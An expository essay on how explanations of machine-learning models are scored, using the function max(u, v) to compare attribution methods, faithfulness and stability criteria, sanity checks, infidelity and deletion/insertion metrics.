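# Evaluating explanations of models whose behaviour varies across inputs

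## Models, explanations and the scores given to explanations

A machine-learning model takes an input, such as an image, a sentence or a loan application, and returns an output, such as a label or a number. A large neural network has so many learned parameters that nobody can tell why it returned a particular output just by reading them. Explainability research develops methods that produce explanations, which are statements, in any form, of why a model gave its output. Researchers also evaluate these explanations, mostly by giving them numerical scores. Scoring gets difficult when a model responds in different ways to different inputs, because a change in the explanation from one input to the next may be an error of the explanation method or an accurate record of the model.

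Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, treat the model and the explanation method as two functions, f and e. For an input x, f(x) is the model's output and e(x) is the explanation of that output. If a classifier names the type of landscape in a photograph, f(x) might be "savannah" and e(x) might be "contains a zebra". For a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of tests, e(x) is the list of test results on the path that x took. Some explanation methods draw random samples, so Dasgupta and colleagues fix the random seed to give each input one explanation.

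*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies three forms of explanation for language models: highlighted parts of the input text, explanations in ordinary sentences, and the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

### Feature attributions

A feature attribution gives each part of the input (such as a pixel, word or table column) a number representing its influence on the output. Five methods of computing these attributions come up often.

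The simplest explanation is the gradient, the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each feature. It measures how much a tiny change in each feature would move the output. Its known weakness is that a feature can matter a great deal and still have a derivative of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x accounts for the whole output.

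Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, for instance a black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the example above, with baseline 0, the method gives x an attribution of 1.

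*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), switches parts of the input on and off, records the model's outputs, and fits a small linear model to them, with more weight on the samples closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses the Shapley value from game theory. It introduces the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected output, and averages these changes over every possible order.

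These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with a model that multiplies two numbers, at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients credits each number with 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), it credits the first number with 0 and the second with 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both results explain the same output of the same model, but they compare it with different baselines.

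### A model with two regions

The difficulty about changing explanations arises even in a very small model. Let f(u, v) = max(u, v). Where u is larger, the output is u and the gradient is (1, 0), and where v is larger, the output is v and the gradient is (0, 1). The function has a corner along the line u = v, so it has no gradient there.

The inputs (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) lie about 0.028 apart, and both give the output 0.51. At the first, raising u by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, but raising v by 0.01 doesn't change it. At the second, the roles of u and v are swapped. The attributions below use (0, 0) as the baseline where a method needs one.

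| Method | At (0.51, 0.49) | At (0.49, 0.51) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.51, 0) | (0, 0.51) |
| SmoothGrad, noise of standard deviation 0.01 | (0.92, 0.08) | (0.08, 0.92) |
| SmoothGrad, noise of standard deviation 0.1 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| Shapley values | (0.265, 0.245) | (0.245, 0.265) |

The gradient and Integrated Gradients flip completely between the two regions. The corner is not a problem for Integrated Gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, showed that the method gives the same attributions on networks containing ReLU and max functions as on smooth approximations of those networks. SmoothGrad's value for u is the share of noisy copies in which u is still the larger, so heavier noise makes the values in the two regions more similar.

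Shapley values hardly change. If u enters first, it raises the output from 0 to 0.51 and v adds nothing. If v enters first, it raises the output to 0.49 and u adds the last 0.02. The averages are 0.265 for u and 0.245 for v. (LIME gives the same two coefficients if it weights the four on-off combinations of u and v equally.) These values also describe max(u, v) accurately, since v alone would have given nearly the same output. They measure what each number contributes when either might be absent, whereas the gradient measures the effect of a small change.

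Proponents of Integrated Gradients and of Shapley values have both used minimum or maximum functions as test cases. Sundararajan and colleagues take min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), where Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ and the Shapley calculation splits it evenly. They call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". Lundberg and Lee told participants about three men who earn money according to the best score any of them gets. The men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and earn $5. Shapley values divide this into $3, $2 and $0, while Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline would give the first man all $5. The participants' divisions agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

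### Local and global explanations

All the attributions in the table are local explanations, meaning that each explains the output on one input and may also hold for nearby inputs. A global explanation covers the whole range of inputs. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation as a simple model that approximates f well. The explanation is local if it approximates f well within some distance r of one input, and global if it does so over the whole region in which people intend to use f.

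For max(u, v), "the output equals u" is a perfect local explanation within a ball of radius r around (0.51, 0.49) as long as r is below 0.014, the distance to the line u = v. With r = 0.03, the ball includes (0.49, 0.51), where the explanation predicts 0.49 but the model returns 0.51. The error is only 0.02, so a test that compares only outputs would barely detect it, even though the explanation gives the wrong variable for that point. The global explanation, "the output is the larger of the two numbers", holds on both sides of the line.

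Few real models allow a global explanation that short. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an explanation that is accurate near one input may not be accurate everywhere, since a feature that matters a lot overall may not matter for a particular input, and vice versa. They consider it an open challenge to produce global explanations of complex models that are both faithful and understandable. This difficulty is a large part of why local methods became so popular.

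### Why explanations need scores

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. Earlier work had often conflated the two. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is probably worse off than with no explanation.

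An explanation that looks implausible can be useful if it accurately describes the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had a shortcut available, which the odd explanation revealed. Anyone who graded explanations by how sensible they looked would have given this one a low score.

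Comparing an explanation with the true reasons would settle the matter, but for most models the true reasons are unknown. With max(u, v) anyone can check the attribution against the formula. With a trained network, Sun writes, there is no observable ground truth for the model's reasoning, so researchers judge faithfulness by indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. Asking people does not fill the gap. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. (The story of the three men escapes this objection, since the participants knew the rule. What their answers measured was how people like to share out credit.)

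Smilkov and colleagues ran into the problem with image classifiers. Gradient maps of these networks look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over parts of the picture that seem irrelevant. These pixels might be central to the network's decision, or they might reflect meaningless small-scale fluctuations in the derivatives. The researchers moved an image towards a noisy copy, by so little that the start and end points looked identical to a person. The network classified every image on the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel varied sharply. They took this as a reason to prefer local averages, and found that SmoothGrad's maps looked more coherent, but they had no ground truth and compared the maps by eye. A cleaner map may be a better explanation, or it may have averaged away something the network does. The table above has a small example of such a loss, where SmoothGrad with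 heavy noise splits the score almost evenly between u and v, even though only u affects the output near that input.

Scores are meant to replace judging explanations by eye. Most measure either faithfulness, by comparing the explanation with the model, or stability, by comparing explanations of similar inputs. But *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that existing criteria can give opposite assessments of the same explanation. It traces this to differences over how to interpret the explanation as a claim about the model, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results.

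### Three meanings of "model behaviour"

Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase "what the model does", which can refer to the output, to how the output depends on the input, or to the internal computation. The function max(u, v) has the same output at (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), but small changes affect the output only through u at the first input and only through v at the second. The formula doesn't determine the internal computation, because there are many ways to compute a maximum. A network could compute v + ReLU(u − v), with the ReLU unit active only at the first input, or u + ReLU(v − u), with the unit active only at the second. A program could instead compute (u + v + |u − v|)/2, using the same arithmetic for both inputs.

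*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the workings of networks, distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic study. Behavioural study treats the model as a black box and looks at pairs of inputs and outputs, while mechanistic study examines the activations and parameters that produce the outputs. Enough input-output pairs will reveal how the output depends on the input, but not necessarily the mechanism. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives an example in which a network with feedback loops and a simple chain without loops respond identically to inputs after a set delay, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish them. On a measure of how integrated a network's internal activity is, however, the looped network scores 0.28 bits and the chain scores zero.

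Anyone evaluating an explanation therefore has to decide which of these things it is supposed to describe. Sundararajan and colleagues choose the dependence of output on input. They require that two networks with the same output on every input receive the same attributions, because dividing credit among input features makes no reference to how a network is built. An attribution that meets this requirement cannot distinguish the three ways of computing a maximum, and an evaluation should not penalise it for that. Jacovi and Goldberg instead define faithfulness by the model's "true reasoning process", which sounds more like the internal computation. They also note that many tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They leave the assumption's validity for later discussion, but the three programs for max(u, v) are a counterexample if reasoning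 means internal computation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also identify an assumption about single models, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. The gradient of max(u, v) fails this test on the inputs (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), although it correctly describes the effect of a small change at both. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of the mathematical definitions behind such scores, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe that a faithful explanation of a fast-changing function may have to change fast too. The output of max(u, v) changes slowly, but its dependence on u and v changes abruptly, so it is unclear whether the change in explanation between these two inputs should raise or lower its score.

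## The argument that explanations must vary because models do

The gradient of max(u, v) flips between (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), and there is a simple argument that it should:

1. A faithful explanation of the output at x describes what drives the output at x.
2. What drives the output differs between inputs.
3. So a faithful explanation differs between some inputs.
4. So a score that rewards explanations for staying the same, whatever the model does, can prefer an unfaithful explanation to a faithful one.

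The argument works for max(u, v) because a correct description of how small changes affect the output has to name u at one input and v at the other. A score that only rewards sameness would rank (1, 0) at both inputs above the correct pair, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The conclusion is only that such a score can go wrong, and one example is enough to show that. It doesn't follow that stable explanations are usually unfaithful. The main problem is the premise that what drives the output differs between inputs, because "what drives the output" can mean several things.

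### What has to differ between inputs

Explanations need not vary across inputs just because the model's output does. The function f(u, v) = 2u + v gives 3 at (1, 1) and 5 at (1, 3), but its gradient is (2, 1) everywhere. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) notes that the gradient of every linear model w · x is w at all inputs. SmoothGrad also gives w, since averaging identical gradients changes nothing. For these methods, the correct explanation of a linear model is the same at every input.

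Other attributions of the same model do vary with the input. Gradient times input, which multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, gives (2u, v), as does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. (Adebayo and colleagues print half this value for linear models, but then the attributions would not add up to the change in output.) *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) for Shapley values that break the dependence between features, where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ its average value.

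| Attribution of 2u + v | At (1, 1) | At (1, 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Shapley values, average input (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |

Every entry is correct. The gradient is the rise in output per unit of each feature, which is the same everywhere for a linear model, with or without an added constant. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the difference between the output and a fixed reference value among the features, so they must change whenever the output changes.

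The premise therefore needs to be that the particular fact the explanation is meant to describe differs between inputs. Nobody can check this without first specifying that fact.

A constant explanation can also be faithful to a nonlinear model if it is a general rule. For example, a reader can apply the global explanation of max(u, v) to any input to work out which number matters. Subhash and colleagues point out that stability under changes to the input is not an issue for global explanations, because they don't depend on the input. The argument therefore applies only to local explanations of something that varies.

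### The constant explanation

Suppose one method returns (0, 1) as the gradient of max(u, v) at every input, which is wrong wherever u is larger. Another returns (7, −3) at every input, which is wrong everywhere. Between the two inputs near the corner, neither explanation changes, while the true gradient changes by √2. Any score that measures only how little an explanation changes will therefore rank both methods equally, and above the true gradient.

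Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, raised this problem with their own measure, max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in an explanation within a set distance of an input. A constant explanation minimises it, even if the constant is nonsense. They added that some explanations may be naturally sensitive, because the model is sensitive or because the explanation itself consists of sensitivity measurements. Forcing the sensitivity down might then push the explanation towards a meaningless constant. They therefore used max-sensitivity together with a separate measure of faithfulness, and found that moderate smoothing often improved both.

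In *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) make the same criticism of a related stability score, because a method that gave every input the same explanation, "no matter how wrong it is", would be perfectly stable. They study counterfactual explanations, which show a nearby input that the model puts in a different class. Two neighbouring inputs can have very different counterfactuals because they lie closest to different parts of the boundary between classes. A poor stability score may therefore reflect the shape of that boundary rather than a fault in the method.

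Counterfactuals partly rule out the constant explanation, because a counterfactual must belong to a different class from the input. A single fixed example therefore can't be used for inputs of its own class, though it could still be used for all the others. A bank could show every rejected applicant the same approved application. It would be a genuine example of an approval, but most applicants could have been approved with much smaller changes than matching it would require.

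*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines a reliability index as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the expected change in an explanation under small changes such as noise in the input. A constant explanation has Δ = 0 and gets the top score of 1. In the paper's benchmark, gradient-based and Shapley-based methods were often unstable, while mutual information and HSIC were among the measures with consistently higher scores. Both measure the statistical dependence between a feature and the output over a whole dataset. The paper treats them as reference baselines that give no local attributions, and offers the index as a complement to tests of faithfulness. That caution is necessary because a measure computed over a whole dataset will naturally look stable next to one computed for a single input.

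Some researchers are more optimistic about stability. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful explanations, and that some findings should then hold across different methods. But robustness doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because the constant explanation is robust and need not be faithful. Agreement between methods that could easily have disagreed is better evidence. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, ask for such agreement and also require each method to be robust. They acknowledge, however, that the studies they cite only show that failing these criteria damages trust in an explanation. How closely meeting the criteria correlates with being correct is an open empirical question.

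### Must different inputs get different explanations?

An obvious remedy for the constant explanation is to require explanations to change. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, a master's thesis, proposes three axioms for methods that assign importance to features. Identical inputs must have identical explanations, similar inputs must have similar explanations, and non-identical inputs cannot have identical explanations. Honegger calls the last of these separability. For inputs a and b with explanations εₐ and ε_b and a distance d, it requires:

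d(xₐ, x_b) ≠ 0 ⟹ d(εₐ, ε_b) > 0

In one of the thesis's examples, a model values two houses at 400,000 each. Honegger argues that the feature importances must differ because the houses have different features.

Separability rules out the constant explanation, but it also rules out correct ones. The gradient of 2u + v violates it at every pair of inputs. The usual explanation of a decision tree violates it whenever two inputs reach the same leaf, the end of a path through the tree. Suppose a tree approves a loan if the applicant's income is above 30,000 and their debts are below 5,000. Ana earns 40,000 and owes 1,000, and Ben earns 90,000 and owes 2,000. They reach the same leaf and get the same explanation, "income above 30,000, debts below 5,000". The tree checked nothing else, so any difference between their explanations would have to be about something it doesn't use.

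Quoting each applicant's own figures would satisfy the axiom. Ana's explanation would be that an income of 40,000 and debts of 1,000 are sufficient for approval, which is true but less useful. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) points out that explanations built from the tests along the path are much more informative about which values would suffice than explanations that quote exact values. Separability would favour the explanations that quote exact values.

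Honegger allows an exception. If a fraud detector receives a weather feature that has no bearing on fraud, two transactions that differ only in the weather should get the same explanation. The thesis handles this by assuming that the model has no more degrees of freedom than it needs. But the axiom still fails in the loan example, where the tree uses both income and debts and only the difference between 40,000 and 90,000 is irrelevant. Extending the exception from irrelevant features to irrelevant differences would fix this. The axiom would then require different explanations only where inputs differ in a way that matters to the fact under explanation, which is the same as the reworded premise.

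Another response is to tolerate some violations. Honegger recommends judging methods by how often they satisfy the axioms. Schuster and Boge want distinct explanations for distinct input-output pairs, but they relax this to a limit, λ, on the probability that two pairs far apart get nearly the same explanation. They expect legitimate cases of shared explanations to be rare, but decision trees produce them routinely. If a tree sorts 20,000 houses evenly into eight leaves, each house shares its explanation with 2,499 others. The gradient of a linear model is the same for every pair, so it would exceed any limit below 1. The right value of λ depends on how many different explanations the model requires, and an evaluator who already knew that would have little need for the test.

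Schuster and Boge have a good reason for wanting some condition of this kind. Tiny changes to an image can drastically change a network's prediction, and a method that gave the same explanation before and after such a change would hide this weakness. But here the model responds differently to the two inputs, which is a much better reason to expect different explanations than a difference in the inputs alone.

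### Explanations that vary without using the model

Producing an explanation that changes with the input is easy. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image, gives a different picture for almost every photograph, but it has no access to the model and so cannot explain what the model does. Adebayo and colleagues found that its pictures look strikingly similar to the maps that some attribution methods produce.

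To find out which methods really depend on the model, they held the input fixed and changed the model, in two ways:

- **Randomising the parameters.** They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output end and working back layer by layer. For Inception v3, an image classifier, this took 17 steps. At each step they compared the new map with the original, using measures such as rank correlation. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest alone.
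- **Randomising the labels.** They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images this network did no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The gradient changed substantially in both tests, and so did GradCAM, a method based on the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, gave almost the same map however much of the network was randomised. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM. Someone using either of these guided methods to look for a fault in a network would see much the same map whether or not the network had learned anything.

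Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. The rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. The linear model helps to explain this. With random weights, its gradient is white noise, but Integrated Gradients multiplies that noise by the image and returns a noisy copy of it. The entries (2u, v) in the table above also vary partly because u and v do. Some of the variation in such an explanation therefore comes from the input and contains no information about the model.

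An explanation that looks like an edge map may still be correct, however. Adebayo and colleagues also analyse a network that applies a single convolutional filter, followed by ReLU units, and sums their outputs. The derivative for each pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is constant within a uniform patch of the image and changes at an edge, so the network's true gradient highlights edges.

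Passing these tests also shows little about whether an explanation is correct. A method that scrambled the weights and the image into a meaningless pattern would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did. People sometimes infer more from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the parameter test to an image classifier called HiT, finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but not that they describe the model correctly.

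### Explanations more robust than the model

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) pose the most serious challenge to the argument. They hold that similar inputs should get similar explanations, but ask whether this still applies when the model itself is not robust. Their example is an image classifier that relies on both the object in the picture and background noise. The object matters for every image, but the noisy pixels that matter differ from one image to the next, which raises the question of whether an explanation should include those pixels.

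Their answer depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging the model probably wants an exact account of everything that influenced the output, including the noise. Someone trying to understand both the model and the phenomenon it models needs the explanation to focus on stable, relevant aspects of the input, such as those the model uses consistently across nearby inputs. They suggest that explanations for this second purpose may need to be more robust than the model.

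On debugging, this agrees with the argument, because the explanation should change if the influences change from image to image. For the other purpose, the explanation describes which features the model uses consistently around x, rather than what drives the output at x. That question has its own correct answers, and they still vary with the input. For max(u, v), within a distance of 0.1, the model uses only u around (0.9, 0.1), only v around (0.1, 0.9), and neither consistently around (0.51, 0.49). An explanation of consistent use would change more gradually than the gradient if it allowed for degrees of consistency.

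Smoothing also changes which function is being explained. Averaging a function's gradients over noisy inputs gives the gradient of the function's average over those inputs, so SmoothGrad's near-even split between u and v under heavy noise is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of max(u, v). The split is accurate for the blurred function but not for the original. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) describes smoothing methods in general as explaining a surrogate model, and calls the resulting discrepancy the explanation gap.

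Mehrpanah and colleagues also tested whether the speckled look of gradient maps, which SmoothGrad was meant to clean up, comes from the model. They trained networks that were identical except for how sharply their ReLU units switched on, using ten random seeds for each dataset. Networks with sharper units had gradient maps with more fine-grained variation. So at least part of the apparent noise is a real property of ordinary ReLU networks, and removing it removes information about them. This is only indirect evidence that explanations should change rapidly from one input to the next, because the experiment measured variation between the pixels of a single map, not between the maps of different inputs. However, they connect the two with a theorem that, for data such as images, links fine detail in the gradient map to sharp changes in the network's output.

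An explanation that is less faithful to the model can be better for learning about the world. Chen and colleagues compared interventional Shapley values, which give credit only to features the model uses, with observational Shapley values, which also give credit to features correlated with those. In a model of mortality risk that had no access to body mass index, the observational values still gave that feature some credit.

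Interventional and observational Shapley values each did better at a different task. The first task was to help loan applicants lower their risk of default as predicted by a particular model. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one by one. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more. The second task was to find the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that a simulated drug response depended on. The observational ranking recovered more of them. The model, a sparse regression called Lasso, tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group and drop the rest, so an explanation faithful to the model missed some of the causes.

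The gene result supports Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's view that the purpose matters, but it doesn't refute the argument, because the observational values are a better guide to the genes but a worse account of the Lasso model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) addresses the extreme case, where nobody can query the model. Its method estimates attributions from the data and the model's predictions alone, so it can only aim to be true to the data.

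Changing the model can sometimes avoid the conflict. When Chen and colleagues replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, a regression that keeps correlated features together, the model spread credit among related genes, and so did the interventional values. Mehrpanah and colleagues likewise got smoother gradient maps from networks with smoother units, without any averaging afterwards. In both cases, the explanation has the desired property and still describes the model in use.

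## Faithfulness at a single input

Suppose a model computes max(u, v). At the input (0.8, 0.2), it outputs 0.8. Many explanations are correct at that input, including "the output equals u", "the output equals u + v − 0.2" and "the output is always 0.8". Only the model's outputs on other inputs can distinguish them, so every score for faithfulness at one input has to compare the model's output there with its outputs elsewhere. Evaluators choose those other inputs, and an explanation that scores perfectly under one choice can score worse under another than an explanation that says the output is constant.

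### Infidelity

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed alongside max-sensitivity, measures how well an attribution predicts changes in the output. The evaluator first picks a distribution of changes to the input, such as "lower one feature, chosen at random, by 0.1". The calculation then has four steps:

1. Draw a change I and record how much the output drops between x and x − I.
2. Multiply each feature's change by its attribution and add up the results. This is the drop that the attribution predicts.
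3. Square the gap between the predicted drop and the actual one.
4. Repeat for many changes and take the average.

As a formula:

infidelity = E[(I · e(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Lower infidelity is better. At (0.8, 0.2), lowering u by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1, and lowering v by 0.1 does nothing. The gradient, (1, 0), predicts both results exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The constant explanation (0.5, 0.5) predicts a drop of 0.05 in both cases and is wrong by 0.05 each time, so its infidelity is 0.0025.

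The gradient doesn't always win, though. The table gives the infidelity of both explanations at two inputs, for three kinds of change.

| Change to one feature at a time | Gradient, (0.8, 0.2) | Constant, (0.8, 0.2) | Gradient, (0.51, 0.49) | Constant, (0.51, 0.49) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower it by 0.01 | 0 | 0.000025 | 0 | 0.000025 |
| Lower it by 0.1 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0032 | 0.0017 |
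| Set it to 0 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.12 | 0.058 |

At (0.51, 0.49), lowering u by 0.1 reduces the output by only 0.02, because v is then the larger number. The gradient predicts a drop of 0.1 and the constant explanation predicts 0.05, which is closer. The gradient is exactly right about changes of 0.01. It is less accurate than the constant explanation in the lower rows because those rows cover changes that it doesn't describe.

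Yeh and colleagues worked out which explanation has the lowest infidelity for several kinds of change to the input. If each change alters one feature by a tiny amount, the best explanation is the gradient. If each change sets one feature to zero, the best explanation is occlusion, which records how far the output drops when each feature is removed. If the changes set random groups of features to zero, with particular weights on the group sizes, the best explanation is the Shapley value. The evaluator's choice of changes therefore partly determines how methods rank by infidelity.

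The units of an attribution also matter. Occlusion and Shapley values give each feature's total contribution, so they minimise infidelity only after division by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients gives (0.8, 0) at (0.8, 0.2), and using those numbers directly in the formula with changes of 0.1 gives an infidelity of 0.0002. Dividing each contribution by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the rates (1, 0), which have an infidelity of 0. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing attributions that give totals separately from those that give rates.

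The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) keeps a catalogue of evaluation metrics that includes several closely related to infidelity. Some change all the features at random, and others set small groups to zero. Many measure the correlation between predicted and observed changes instead of the squared gap, which makes them much more lenient because correlation doesn't depend on scale. For example, at (0.8, 0.2), setting u to zero lowers the model's output by 0.6, and setting v to zero doesn't change it. The nonsense explanation (7, −3) correlates perfectly with those two results.

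### The size of the neighbourhood

The table above suggests that the size of the changes matters as much as their kind. An explanation's neighbourhood is the set of inputs over which an evaluator tests it. For max(u, v), an exact formula relates the best explanation to the size of the neighbourhood.

Suppose the changes are Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, added independently to u and v. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that the linear model that fits f best under such noise has the same weights as SmoothGrad, given enough samples. Those weights also minimise infidelity, since the noise averages to zero. For max(u, v), SmoothGrad's weight on u is the probability that the noisy u exceeds the noisy v. The difference between the two noise terms has standard deviation s√2, which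 gives

weight on u = Φ((u − v) / (s√2))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The weight on v is whatever remains of 1.

| Width s | Weight on u at (0.8, 0.2) | At (0.51, 0.49) | At (0.49, 0.51) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Between the two inputs near the corner, the best explanation moves a distance of 1.41 for the narrow neighbourhood (s = 0.005) but only 0.16 for the wide one (s = 0.1). How much an explanation should vary between these inputs therefore depends on s, and a method whose explanation nearly flips is right for the narrow neighbourhood but wrong for the wide one.

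Agarwal and colleagues also proved a limit on how quickly such explanations can change from one input to the next, which is inversely proportional to s. (Their printed limit, the largest gradient divided by 2s, is slightly too low. For max(u, v) with s = 0.1 it allows a rate of 5, but the explanation near the corner changes at a rate of 5.6.)

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) extend this idea to eight attribution methods. They show that each fits a linear model to f, and that the methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. For the neighbourhood, SmoothGrad uses the input plus Gaussian noise, Integrated Gradients uses scaled-down copies of the input, and LIME and SHAP use copies with some features switched off. This helps explain why methods disagree so often. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks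 in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let G be the permitted class of explanations, such as all linear models, and define

d(f, G) = the smallest worst-case error that any explanation in G can achieve over all inputs

The theorem guarantees that, however accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood of an input, its worst error is at least d(f, G) in another neighbourhood of the same input. For max(u, v) on the unit square, with linear explanations that may include a constant term, d(f, G) is 0.25. A linear function's values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). For max(u, v) these sums are 1 and 2, so the sizes of the errors at the four corners must add up to at least 1, and at least one error must be 0.25 or more.

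The theorem is less damaging than its name suggests. It only rules out an explanation that is best for every neighbourhood and every measure of error. Once both are specified, there is still a best explanation. The proof finds an input where the explanation is bad and then picks a neighbourhood that includes it, but that neighbourhood may not matter in practice. If the model is itself linear, d(f, G) is zero and there is no conflict.

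An experiment by Han and colleagues shows the same effect with neighbourhoods that evaluators do use. They trained a neural network to predict countries' life expectancy from 20 features and explained its predictions for 100 test cases. They then altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest, which should barely affect the output if the ranking is right. When they set those features to zero, LIME, SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. They found the same pattern on credit data and when they altered the highest-ranked features.

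Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods by whether they exactly recover a model that is simple enough. On a linear regression, the gradient and SmoothGrad passed this test. The other five methods failed because they returned the weights multiplied by the input, but those products are correct contributions, like (2u, v) for 2u + v. The principle therefore favours rates over contributions, and someone who wants contributions has little reason to adopt it.

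### Removing parts of the input

With images and text, evaluators usually remove parts of the input and watch the model's confidence. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the full input. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two such scores for image classifiers, both of which begin by ranking the pixels by their attributions:

- **Deletion.** Remove the pixels in order, most important first, and plot p against the share removed. If the ranking is good, p falls quickly and the area under the curve is small.
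- **Insertion.** Start with a blurred copy of the image and restore the pixels in the same order. If the ranking is good, p rises quickly and the area is large.

With d features, and S_k for the k highest-ranked ones, the areas are approximately

deletion = (1/d) Σₖ p(x without S_k)

insertion = (1/d) Σₖ p(x with only S_k)

where k runs from 1 to d. To apply this to max(u, v) at (0.8, 0.2), let the output stand in for p and replace removed features with 0. If u ranks first, the outputs during deletion are 0.2 and 0, with an average of 0.1. If v ranks first, they are 0.8 and 0, with an average of 0.4. Insertion gives 0.8 and 0.5 respectively, so both scores prefer to put u first, which is correct. But they use only the order, so (1, 0), (0.51, 0.49) and (7, −3) all get the best possible marks.

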